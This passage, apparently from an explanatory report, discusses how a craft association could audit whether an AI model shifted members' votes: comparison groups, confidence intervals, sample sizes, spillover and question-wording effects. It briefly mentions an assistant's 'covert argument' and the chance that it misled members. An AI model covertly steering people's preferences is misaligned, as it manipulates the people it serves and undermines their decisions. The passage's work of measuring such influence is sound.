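Support for tools fell by 5 percentage points among people who used the assistant. It also fell by 1.5 points among people who didn't, perhaps because of news about tool prices, so the best estimate of the assistant's effect is 3.5 points. Without a comparison group, the association would attribute all 5 points to the assistant.

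If about a tenth of each group changed sides in either direction, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from roughly 0.7 to 6.3 points, so the assistant probably reduced support for tools. It is much less certain that the assistant reversed the association's verdict, because tools led by only 10 votes in a sample of 1,000 without it, and the wider membership could easily favour the split plan anyway. An audit that reported only which option won with and without the assistant would hide this uncertainty.

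The first step should collect whichever data the fairness test needs: votes, rankings, ratings or each person's comparison of the shares. If the association wants to know whether a verdict is stable, it also has to ask again after members have lived with the result. It can separate the effect of the result from other changes only if some workshops get a different plan.

### What the audit costs

The association would need nearly 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 percentage point, which is about the size that Velez and colleagues estimated for covert argument. This again assumes that a tenth of people change sides. The workshop's five members are too few to learn anything useful by auditing themselves, so they would have to rely on an audit by the developer or by an association that pooled data from many workshops.

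Members also talk to one another. If Ana uses the assistant and repeats its arguments to Dov, who is in the comparison group, the audit will understate the assistant's influence. The association could avoid this by assigning whole workshops either to use the assistant or to go without it, which would also show how often workshops' verdicts change. But people in the same workshop tend to think alike, so a thousand members in 200 workshops provide less information than a thousand unconnected people.

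Asking for preferences can change them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that answers depend on the wording and order of questions, and on whether people choose, rate or price the options. Someone who has to rank three plans in January may start to care about a choice they had never considered. Both groups answer the same questions, so comparing them removes most of this effect from the estimate of the assistant's influence, but the effect remains in the verdicts. The association could add a third group that answers only at the end, though this would require recruiting more people.

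Members of the comparison group also go without help that might have corrected a mistake about the lathe, and the vote has to wait until the audit is over. Some of them will use another assistant anyway. Many will have used one for years, so the first round can record their preferences from before they discussed this question, but not from before any assistant influenced them. Everyone has to trust the auditor with a record of their views. People who suspect that the first round will decide the outcome have a reason to answer tactically. A new version of the model may have a different slant, and then the association would have to start again.

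Finally, the association should decide what to do if the two groups reach different verdicts before it sees the results. It could hold a second discussion, delay the decision or vote using the later preferences. If it waits, each side will find reasons to use the verdict it prefers, with supporters of tools favouring the comparison group's verdict and supporters of the split plan opposing it. The verdicts may differ because the assistant misled people, or because the comparison group lacked information that would have changed its mind. Reading a sample of the conversations would help to tell which.
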